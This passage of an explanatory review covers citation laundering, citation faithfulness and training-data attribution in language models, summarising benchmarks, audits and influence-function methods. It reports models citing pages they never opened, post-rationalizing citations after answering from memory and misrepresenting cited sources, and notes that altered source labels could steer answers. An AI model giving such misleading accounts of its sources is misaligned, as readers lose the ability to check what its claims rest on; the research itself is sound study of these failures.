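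Stronger models can follow instructions just as closely. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol counted each source once, as Shao and colleagues instructed, even when this made their answers worse. Kawada and Kellis found that claiming a source for a message changed how much weight models gave it, even if nothing in the conversation confirmed the claim. Someone who can write or alter a source label may therefore be able to determine a model's answer, though Jiao and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks.

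A system that uses labels needs a reliable model to write them, and that model needs testing on good sources as well as weak ones. Mistral 7B flagged every weak case, but it also flagged nearly all of the 96 controls and labelled only one as independent. Nine models labelled every case in both sets correctly, including the inexpensive GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini also laundered none of the weak claims when it answered directly, so skipping the labels would be simpler for a single question. Labels make more sense when several models will reuse the same judgment.

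The original labels also had no category for one good source that many pages repeat, so the researchers added a count of independent sources to the version they released. They tested passing along only one claim at a time. A report with fifty claims would need fifty judgments, each attached to the right sentence, and the researchers did not test whether models can keep track of that many.

### Real pages and missing origins

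Laundering rates depend heavily on which model writes the test cases. GPT-4o-mini laundered 96 of the 100 cases that Claude Opus wrote, but only 11 of o3's 30 and 14 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 30. The five models with the lowest rates laundered none of these new cases, but Claude Sonnet accepted only 40% of the controls that Gemini wrote, compared with 79% of the original controls. The division between the stronger and weaker commercial models is therefore much better established than any particular percentage.

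Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 documented cases of circular reporting from the real web, such as the story that a man called Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. When given the pages that repeated each story, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 stories as established and Claude Opus presented 1. Adding a page that exposed the mistake reduced these numbers to 1 and 0.

For ten of the stories, the researchers had the unsourced Wikipedia edit that started the story. Adding this edit didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which still presented seven of the ten stories as established and treated the edit as another source that agreed. In six of the ten cases, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its own claim. One of the original edits had a "citation needed" tag, but the pages that repeated the claim left out the tag.

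These cases show that the problem exists outside invented towns, but they are too few to show how common it is. Models may also have learned in training that some of the stories were false, which would improve their results even if they ignored the sources.

The origin may also be missing from the search results. In a small pilot with 30 cases, GPT-4o-mini laundered only 2 claims when the results included the original page, which presented the claim as a guess. Without that page, it laundered 23. Claude Haiku's count rose from 0 to 5. Every page in the benchmark shows which other pages it cites, but pages on the open web often don't, so a search system would first have to use dates, quotations and similar wording to work out which pages copied from which.

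The researchers collected their results in June and July 2026, and newer models have since replaced the strongest ones they tested. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed labelled reports well in Shao and colleagues' experiment, so they may well use links better than their predecessors, but web pages rarely have such labels.

### Leaving the page

When information is missing, professional fact-checkers go and look for it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students often trusted features that anyone can fake, such as an official-looking design. They tended to read "vertically", staying on the site and studying it closely.

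The fact-checkers read laterally. According to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*, they skimmed a page and then opened other sites in new tabs to learn more about it. They were also choosier about which search results they opened. Stanford News (2017) compares lateral reading to how a navigator takes bearings in unfamiliar territory. It adds that some historians and students read laterally but searched poorly, for example by leaving out the quotation marks needed to find an exact phrase.

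The historians did badly, which is surprising because judging sources is a large part of their work. Close reading is useful for a letter in an archive, where someone has usually already established its origin, but much less useful for a website whose owner controls everything on the page.

Most of the models in LaunderBench couldn't read laterally because they received a fixed set of pages. Jiao and colleagues ran one experiment with a research agent that planned its own searches on a simulated search engine. The retrieved pages listed their references. Even when the search engine could have returned the weak origin, the agent never retrieved it in 30 runs with GPT-4o-mini or 30 with Claude Haiku, although it named the origin in every finished report. GPT-4o-mini stated the claim as established in all 30 of its reports, while Haiku, which received the same references, did so in none.

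## Whether a cited source is the one the model used

The research agents in that last experiment cited a page they had never opened. Most citations are harder to judge, because the model did receive the page and the page does agree with the answer. A reader who follows the link can check that the page supports the claim, but can't see whether the model relied on the page.

### The right citation for the wrong reason

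Citation support depends only on the contents of the document and the statement. Citation faithfulness also requires that the document was in the model's input and affected the statement.

In their Berlin example, Wallat and colleagues give the model two documents. The first says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the second says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" could arrive at its citation in several ways:

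| How the model got the answer | Document it cites | Supported? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read the first document | First | Yes | Yes |
| It remembered the answer, then found a document that agreed | First | Yes | No |
| It remembered the answer, then found a document containing "Berlin" | Second | No | No |

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. Some systems are designed to do something similar, writing the whole answer first and then searching for pages to cite.

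The definition sets no minimum size for the causal effect. If a model would write "Berlin" 97% of the time without the document and 99% of the time with it, the document had some effect, but few people would say the answer came from it.

### Scoring support

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark whose two measures of support many later studies use. Citation recall is the percentage of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, support. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that help support their sentence. As *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains, ALCE looks for irrelevant citations by taking one away and checking whether the others still support the sentence. Researchers often combine the two measures:

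citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer about the Aldmouth storm has four sentences and five citations. The cited pages support three of the sentences, so recall is 75%. Four of the citations help and the fifth leads to a page about the bridge's paint, so precision is 80%. The F1 score is 0.77.

ALCE uses an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text implies another, to judge citations. The model agreed with human judges on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. When it flagged a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time, because it could not detect partial support.

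Even a perfect judge would miss post-rationalization, because a model could answer every question from memory, then find a page that supports each sentence, and score 100% on both measures.

### Taking a source away

To test faithfulness, researchers can remove the document from the model's input and see what happens to the answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, define two quantities for this. Let *r* be the model's statement, *C* everything in its input, and *E* the sentences it cites:

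drop = log P(*r* | *C*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

hold = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C*)

A large drop means the model needed the cited sentences. A hold near zero or above means those sentences were enough without the rest.

Removal works badly when two documents say the same thing. Suppose a model's input contains the regional site's article about the Aldmouth bridge and another reprint. The table gives invented probabilities that the model writes "three hours".

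| Input | Model that relies on the pages | Model that remembers the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both pages | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reprint only | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Regional site only | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Neither page | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Removing either page alone has almost no effect on either model, so both pages look unused. The difference appears only when both are removed. Twenty pages give over a million possible combinations, so a method called ContextCite removes random combinations and estimates the effect of each part from the results.

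In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) argue that removal, whether the answer is right, and whether the model cited the right documents should be measured separately. They tested a small Qwen model on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one document. The model answered 53.5% correctly, but its average citation score was 71.6%, so it often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong. The citation score only compares the cited titles with the benchmark's list of relevant documents, and doesn't check whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

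Ideally, they would measure a document's influence by how far the model's output probabilities shift without it, using a standard measure called KL divergence:

influence of *d* = *D*(P(output | all documents) ‖ P(output | all documents except *d*))

Their software didn't provide these probabilities, so they removed each document in turn, generated a new answer, and scored its difference from the original on a scale of 0 to 1, with 80% of the weight on changed words and 20% on changed citations. This would have required eleven runs per question, and they give results for only one question, which asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly said yes and cited the two right documents, but one of them scored below the threshold for influence, and seven documents the model hadn't cited met the threshold.

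This example is weaker than it looks. The average influence score was 0.97, so the new answers shared almost no words with the original no matter which document was missing. The threshold also depends on the median score, so roughly half the documents count as influential however high or low the scores are.

### Changing a source instead

Unlike removing a fact from the documents, replacing it forces the model to choose between two answers. Abbas and colleagues used false replacements to establish which claims came from memory, then tested whether measures that need less computation could find those claims. The scores below are averages over six models. Each is the chance that a measure ranks a claim from memory above a claim from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

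| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed figure | 0.79 |
| The same kind of comparison, averaged over the whole sentence | 0.67 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.61 |
| Asking an entailment model whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51.

Abbas and colleagues say support checks fail because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit their test, because they had changed the figure in every passage. A claim from memory therefore contradicted the passage it cited, and a good checker should have noticed. The result also shows that these entailment models are poor at spotting a changed date or number.

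Even the best measure mostly detected what the model already knew. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original figure without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. At best, only 45% of the claims that the detector flagged as coming from memory actually did.

This method can also give wrong results. In an early version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the original date could still appear in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, produced answers that included the false figure from the passage, the figure it had learned in training, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. This is probably more useful to a reader than giving only one figure without comment.

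### Four words in the wrong passage

The experiment behind Wallat and colleagues' figure of 57% tested whether adding a few copied words to a passage could lead a model to cite it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and better controls. The model answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the model's answer to the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again.

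In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

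When the researchers added the words to a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere. In the control, without the added words, 100% did, so the high rate is not strong evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues did not run this kind of control, so their 57% may include some citations that the added words did not cause.

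Training a model to give correct answers didn't make its citations detectably more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None improved detectably, and the test would probably have caught a change of seven percentage points. One agent, R-Search, did three points worse on the web-based questions. The agents had learned to run their own searches but were given fixed passages in this test, so they may behave differently in normal use.

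A moved citation doesn't prove that the model didn't use the first passage. The second passage does contain the added words, and the prompt told the model to use the passages, so Khan and Bhuyan accept that some citations may have moved because the model followed the prompt. But a citation is hard to trust as a record of what the model used if adding four words to a passage about a cartoon can move the citation there.

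### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of similar matching inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it simple questions twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then used activation patching, which means copying some of the model's internal values from one run into the other to see which ones change its behaviour.

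Let *L* be how strongly the model prefers to open a citation rather than end the sentence. The effect of a patch on the run with the irrelevant document is

score = (*L* after patching − *L* with irrelevant document) / (*L* with relevant document − *L* with irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the model's preference for citing, and 0 means that it did nothing.

In van Dort and Heuss's example, the document says "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for the capital of Uganda. The model first processes "Uganda" in the document, then passes information about it to the same word in the question. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet changing the model's internal values at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citing behaviour. The values at the answer itself were not among those that mattered most. They conclude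 that citing depends heavily on matching names, in a process that may run alongside answering.

Many parts of the model contribute to citing. Corrupting certain single parts removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring one part usually brought back only 10% to 30%. Strengthening a group of parts by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, where the model had several documents to choose from, strengthening the first group raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the model still failed on almost all of them.

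The design may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts, usually about something else, so a matching name was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A document saying that Kampala is the largest city in Uganda would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they haven't established that answering and citing are separate processes.

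### Citations in commercial systems

Users can't remove a page from a commercial chatbot's live search results, so audits of these systems mostly check whether the cited pages are suitable and support the answer.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini score 761,495 citations. Its scores agreed well with those of human annotators on samples of 200.

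Of these citations, 30.6% failed on fidelity, because the answer distorted the page or made a claim that wasn't in it. The type of source was unsuitable in 27.1%, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question, and the source's purpose was unsuitable in 5.1%, such as an advertisement cited in a factual answer.

Models that represented their sources accurately often cited less suitable ones. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, but only 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. Differences between companies explained 88% of the variation in accuracy and 96% of the variation in source type, so the ten models provide little more evidence of a trade-off than five would.

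All ten models reached the same conclusion on one question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support what the models wrote. A reader who saw only the conclusion could not have told which answers had good sources.

Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the linked pages, and forums were often missing because they block automated visitors. They therefore call their failure rates lower bounds. This is plausible for source type, but nobody knows how accurately the models described the missing pages.

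Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC articles in six languages and collected 12,600 answers.

| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
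| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

How often a chatbot cited sources did not significantly predict its accuracy (rank correlation 0.31, *p* = 0.54). But with six chatbots, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. Some chatbots in the study clearly cited sources less often than others and answered more accurately.

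More than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found no useful page or found the wrong one. One Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12%, apparently for a different group or date, and answered from those. The cited pages supported the answer, and the chatbots may well have used them, but the answer was wrong for the question.

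### References to nothing

A citation can also fail because the source doesn't exist. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, reviews earlier tests of OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The share of faulty references fell from over 70% to under 50% between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

In Szeider's remedy, the model searches DBLP, a database of computer science papers, and picks an entry. Software then copies the entry directly into a file, so the model never writes the reference itself. Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and averaged the results over three runs.

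| Result | Web search | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, direct copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Incomplete | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", much as a medieval scribe might replace an unfamiliar word with a familiar one. Copying the bibliographic entry directly prevents this, but it doesn't help the model choose the right paper, and even a perfect reference doesn't show that the model has read the paper. The test favoured the DBLP tool over web search because all the test papers came from DBLP.

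Real pages can also disappear. In Seo and colleagues' audit, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that were no longer accessible.

### Training and checking citations

Chuang and colleagues turned their removal test into a reward by adding the drop and the hold:

reward = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, already trained to cite, generated ten candidate citations for each statement, and the program kept the one with the highest reward. The researchers then trained the model, without human labels, to prefer these citations to its original ones. Average citation F1 over five tasks rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after this training, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates.

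These scores measure support, as judged by GPT-4o, so they don't establish that the citations became more faithful. The reward also encourages the model to cite both copies of a page, which a reader could mistake for two independent sources. In the Aldmouth example, citing one of the two pages earns log(0.79/0.79), or 0, because the other page still supports the claim. Citing both earns log(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. If the model has memorized the figure, citing both earns only 0.03, so the reward provides almost no guidance about what to cite.

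*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) checks whether sources support claims before the language model writes its final answer. The language model drafts an answer, and an entailment model deletes sentences that the cited passages don't support. The language model then looks for useful evidence in each passage separately, and the entailment model checks that evidence too. Finally, the language model combines the surviving statements and their citations into one answer.

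This raised average citation F1 across four question sets by 6 to 12 points over the best of four other methods, depending on which of five small open models wrote the answers. Accuracy stayed about the same overall but fell on open-ended how and why questions. In one test, leaving out the entailment checks lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but hardly affected accuracy.

The method keeps a sentence that the model wrote from memory as long as a passage seems to agree with it, so it can't detect post-rationalization. The model also rewrites everything in the last step, and the result isn't checked. Abbas and colleagues found that the entailment models they tested often missed changed figures, which suggests another risk.

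Khan and Bhuyan propose a more direct approach, which they have not tried, of penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows a few planted words.

### A faithful citation of a bad report

If a model takes its figure for the Aldmouth bridge from the regional site's article and cites that article, the citation is both supported and faithful, but the figure is still wrong because the keeper misread the clock.

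In Seo and colleagues' audit, 19.8% of citations failed only on source type, meaning that the answer reflected the page reasonably well but the page was a poor choice for the subject. But source type is only a rough guide to reliability, since a blog by the bridge keeper would be a first-hand report and a newspaper article might be a relayed one. Citing five newspapers that all reprinted the same anonymous comment is still citation laundering, even if the model cites them faithfully.

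The news audit shows how little a link can reveal about the source a model used. Every question came from a BBC article, but GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited the BBC, possibly because it restricts automated access. They still answered 85% and 90% of the questions correctly, so they must have found most of the facts elsewhere. The audit did not trace whether those other outlets did their own reporting or rewrote the BBC's.

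## Tracing a model's claims to its training data

When a model answers from memory, the text it learned the claim from is somewhere in its training data, so researchers have no page in the input to remove or alter. They can instead use training data attribution to estimate how the output would change if the model had trained without a certain document, or with less weight on it.

The direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on a document is to delete the document, train the model again and compare the answers. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studied a model with 8 billion weights trained on 365 million passages of web text. Testing every passage this way would take 365 million training runs, so researchers estimate the effects from a model they already have.

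### The influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from the statistics of the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Let *L*(*q*) be the model's loss on a claim *q*, which is higher the less probable the model finds the claim, and let *L*(*z*) be its loss on a training document *z*. In the form given by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*,

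influence of *z* on *q* = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- ∇*L*(*z*) is the document's gradient, a list with one number for each weight. Each number shows how fast the loss on the document would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so the gradient shows how the document pulls on the model.
- ∇*L*(*q*) is the same list for the claim.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a pull into the distance the weights would move.

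A positive score predicts that removing the document would make the claim less probable.

In an invented example, a model has only two weights. The loss curves sharply along the first (curvature 4) and gently along the second (curvature 0.5). The claim's gradient is (2, 2).

| Training document | Gradient | Score without *H*⁻¹ | Score with *H*⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
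| B | (0, 1) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2/0.5 = 4 |

Document A pulls harder on the first weight than B does on the second, but the rest of the training data holds the first weight firmly in place, so removing A would barely move it. Removing B would move the second weight further, so B has more influence.

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the direct calculation takes on the order of *np*² + *p*³ steps for *n* documents and *p* weights. With 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. Some practical methods leave it out and compare only gradients. Others, such as TRAK, K-FAC, its variant EK-FAC, and Chang and colleagues' TrackStar, use a much smaller approximation of it. TrackStar also compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but its index of all the passages still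 took up 87 terabytes.

The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop before that. Sindlinger and colleagues add that training is partly random, so even the direct test can give different results each time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or removed data.

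### Searching the training text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the answer's wording. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for OLMo, a family of open models, by finding word-for-word matches between parts of an answer and the model's full training data, which contains trillions of words and word pieces. It shows the matching documents in real time.

If a model wrote "The Aldmouth bridge stayed open for three hours", such a search might find all forty reprints. A reader could then see who had published the claim, but not whether any of them affected the answer. The model might have learned the figure from a report with different wording, which the search would miss. A common phrase can also match thousands of documents that had nothing to do with the answer.

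BM25, an older search method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, so it doesn't need an exact match. It is the usual baseline for attribution methods, although it uses no information from the model.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

A training document supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. It influences the claim if training on the document made the model more likely to produce that claim. A document can do one without the other, much as a cited page can support an answer that the model got from another source.

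Akyürek and colleagues introduced the task of fact tracing, or finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. They trained a model further on Wikipedia sentences and tested several methods on facts it had learned from those sentences. For each fact, a method scored 1 if the first sentence it listed stated the fact, ½ if the second was the first to do so, and so on. They averaged these scores to get each method's mean reciprocal rank. BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn, which compares gradients from several points in training, scored at most 0.62, even though it ranked only a few hundred candidates per fact.

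The order reversed for invented facts, with TracIn scoring 1.00 and BM25 scoring 0.88. The same entity could appear as "entity-4" in one place and "IV-entity" in another, so BM25 lost much of the benefit of shared words. The model also could not have learned these facts beforehand. When a model has already learned a fact, another sentence stating it barely changes the weights, so a gradient method such as TracIn has little to detect.

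Akyürek and colleagues defined a fact's source as the sentences that stated it. Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately. For each of 5,415 facts, every method picked ten passages from the full set of 365 million. To measure support, they had another model judge whether the passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

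| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, a search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The two text searches were much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more influence on the model. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The passage doesn't mention Shumye, but it may have helped the model associate the name with Ethiopia. Other results look like noise. For the claim that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

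The extra training step shows what a passage would teach a finished model, which may differ from what it taught during training. The step is also a gradient step, so it may favour methods that compare gradients. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training. The gap between influence and support may therefore be smaller in today's models.

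### Removing the easy clues

BM25 may do well because questions and supporting documents use the same words. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, reduced this advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, BM25 then found 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50. A method that compares the directions of gradients found 63%, but so did comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which doesn't estimate influence. A gradient method that didn't adjust for the gradients' size found only 23%.

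In another of the benchmark's tests, attribution methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe training examples among 10,000 harmless ones. For the same Llama model, a gradient method called LESS scored 0.63 out of 1. When the harmless examples included refusals of toxic requests, its score fell to 0.37 because it often flagged the refusals as unsafe. WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them. No method was best at every task in the benchmark.

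In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) made a harder test of whether a method can tell supporting documents from similar ones. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects, trained nine open models on them, and asked questions that each had a short answer in one article. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and style but remove or change the fact that answers the question. For the Aldmouth article, an anti-document might describe the storm, the bridge and the keeper but omit the three hours.

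The table shows how often each method ranked a correct version of the article in its top ten, averaged over the nine models.

| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average of all five forms tested | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

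SteerFuse combines text search with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal state as it reads each document. The researchers trained ScoringModel to match answers to articles, using examples with known sources that included anti-documents as wrong matches, and tested it on other articles. Nobody has such examples for ordinary web text, so a developer would first have to create some. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer.

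### Working backwards from an answer

Most influence methods ask how a training document changed the answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the question. They make two copies of the model and train one towards the answer and the other away from it, for ten steps each. They then calculate

score of *z* = |loss on *z* in the first copy − loss on *z* in the second copy|

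They assume that if learning the answer changes how well the model predicts a passage, then learning the passage changed how well it predicts the answer.

They tested this on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts. Each model wrote some text, and each method picked the ten passages it ranked as most influential. They then trained the model for one step on those ten. The table shows the average change in the probability of the text.

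| Method | Wikipedia | Literature |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 9% | 50% |
| TrackStar | 9% | 56% |
| Gecko | 30% | 216% |
| BM25 | 57% | 103% |
| Bidirectional method | 78% | 355% |

TrackStar did no better than chance on Wikipedia, although the passages it chose had affected the model most in its developers' own experiment. Berdoz and colleagues ran it without an adjustment for the type of question, which may explain part of the difference. For four texts, they also removed the passages each method chose and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by their own method did the most damage.

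Because the score does not account for direction, a passage that made the answer less likely can rank as highly as one that made it more likely. The method also has to process the whole training set twice for every answer, which is practical for the 230 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment but would take a great deal of compute for trillions.

### Forty copies, or no source at all

Removing one of forty reprints from the training data may barely change the model's answer, as with removing one of several matching pages from its input. If removing any one reprint alone lowered the probability of "three hours" by 0.001, the forty effects would add up to only 0.04, even if the reprints together had raised that probability by 0.75.

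Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much repetition harms attribution. They taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights and varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. When that number rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share of the right documents found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25 still performed well because each fact had distinctive words.

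Part of the problem was that the methods averaged over every word in a document, although only a few words stated the fact. The usual loss also shrinks the gradient of words the model has learned well:

usual gradient = (1 − *p*) × log-odds gradient

Here *p* is the probability the model gives the word. When *p* is 99%, the usual gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient, so the better a model has learned "three hours", the harder the phrase is to trace with the usual gradient. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds gradient and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring words. This raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

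The log-odds gradient also helped in a retraining test with the real facts that Akyürek and colleagues had used. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest cut the model's factual accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% before. This is good evidence that earlier methods had missed documents that mattered, though the test covered only knowledge the model gained in later training.

Other facts have no obvious source. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless the name was very common. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

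That small change is the net result of larger losses and gains. The first model answered about 660 of the facts correctly. The second got 261 of those wrong but answered others correctly that the first had missed. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw eliminated a wrong answer that had ranked above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The second model still got about 400 of the original 660 right. The filter may have missed some sentences that used other names, but a model can also produce correct answers from general patterns, such as which answers are common.

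The researchers then used K-FAC to trace the facts that the second model had lost. On average, 66% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned only one part of it, and 19% mentioned both parts. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These scored highly in part because the method's adjustment for size favours very short texts.

The question of which document a model learned a widely known fact from may therefore have no useful answer. Thousands of passages may each have contributed a little, as sources do to a heavily contaminated copy, and some of them may not state the fact. An obscure claim like the one about the Aldmouth bridge is a better candidate for tracing, if the methods can handle the reprints.

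### One training run or every run

Attribution can also focus on one particular model or on models trained on the same data in general. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a method for one particular model that calculates how a small change in a document's weight would have affected the output through every step of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes that method's predictions of how removing data affects the output as nearly perfect.

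*MathaMAGICal* (2026) found limits to this method. For a model with 86 million weights, its predictions for a whole training run had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. For stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million weights, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. The rankings of individual blocks of text also varied between runs, with a correlation of at most 0.09 when the blocks were identical but the random seed, batch size or optimiser changed. Patterns for whole categories of text, such as worked examples, did carry over between runs.

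A claim that one document taught a model something may be true of that model but false of another trained on the same text. The choice of attribution method can also lead to error. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the influence they want to claim.

### Judging attribution by its use

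Researchers can rarely check influence directly in a large model, so they need another way to decide whether attribution works. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, propose judging it by whether it helps developers choose training data. Attribution would have to reveal a property of useful text that developers could look for in new data. Selecting data this way would also have to beat methods that need less compute, when total compute is the same. They say their position fails if it does not.

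One of their examples concerns a small model that produced toxic text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%, because the scores did not distinguish toxic passages from ordinary function words and stray words in harmless text. Studying the scores led to a better method, which discouraged the model from learning small clusters of high-scoring words and reduced toxicity four- to tenfold.

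This is a sensible standard for developers, but it doesn't establish where a claim came from. Matlin and colleagues point out that a model may learn nothing more from a document it has already learned from. A perfect record of how the model learned about the Aldmouth bridge could therefore be exactly what a historian wants but useless for choosing next year's data. A method could also identify useful kinds of text without finding the source of any claim.

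### What a source critic would still lack

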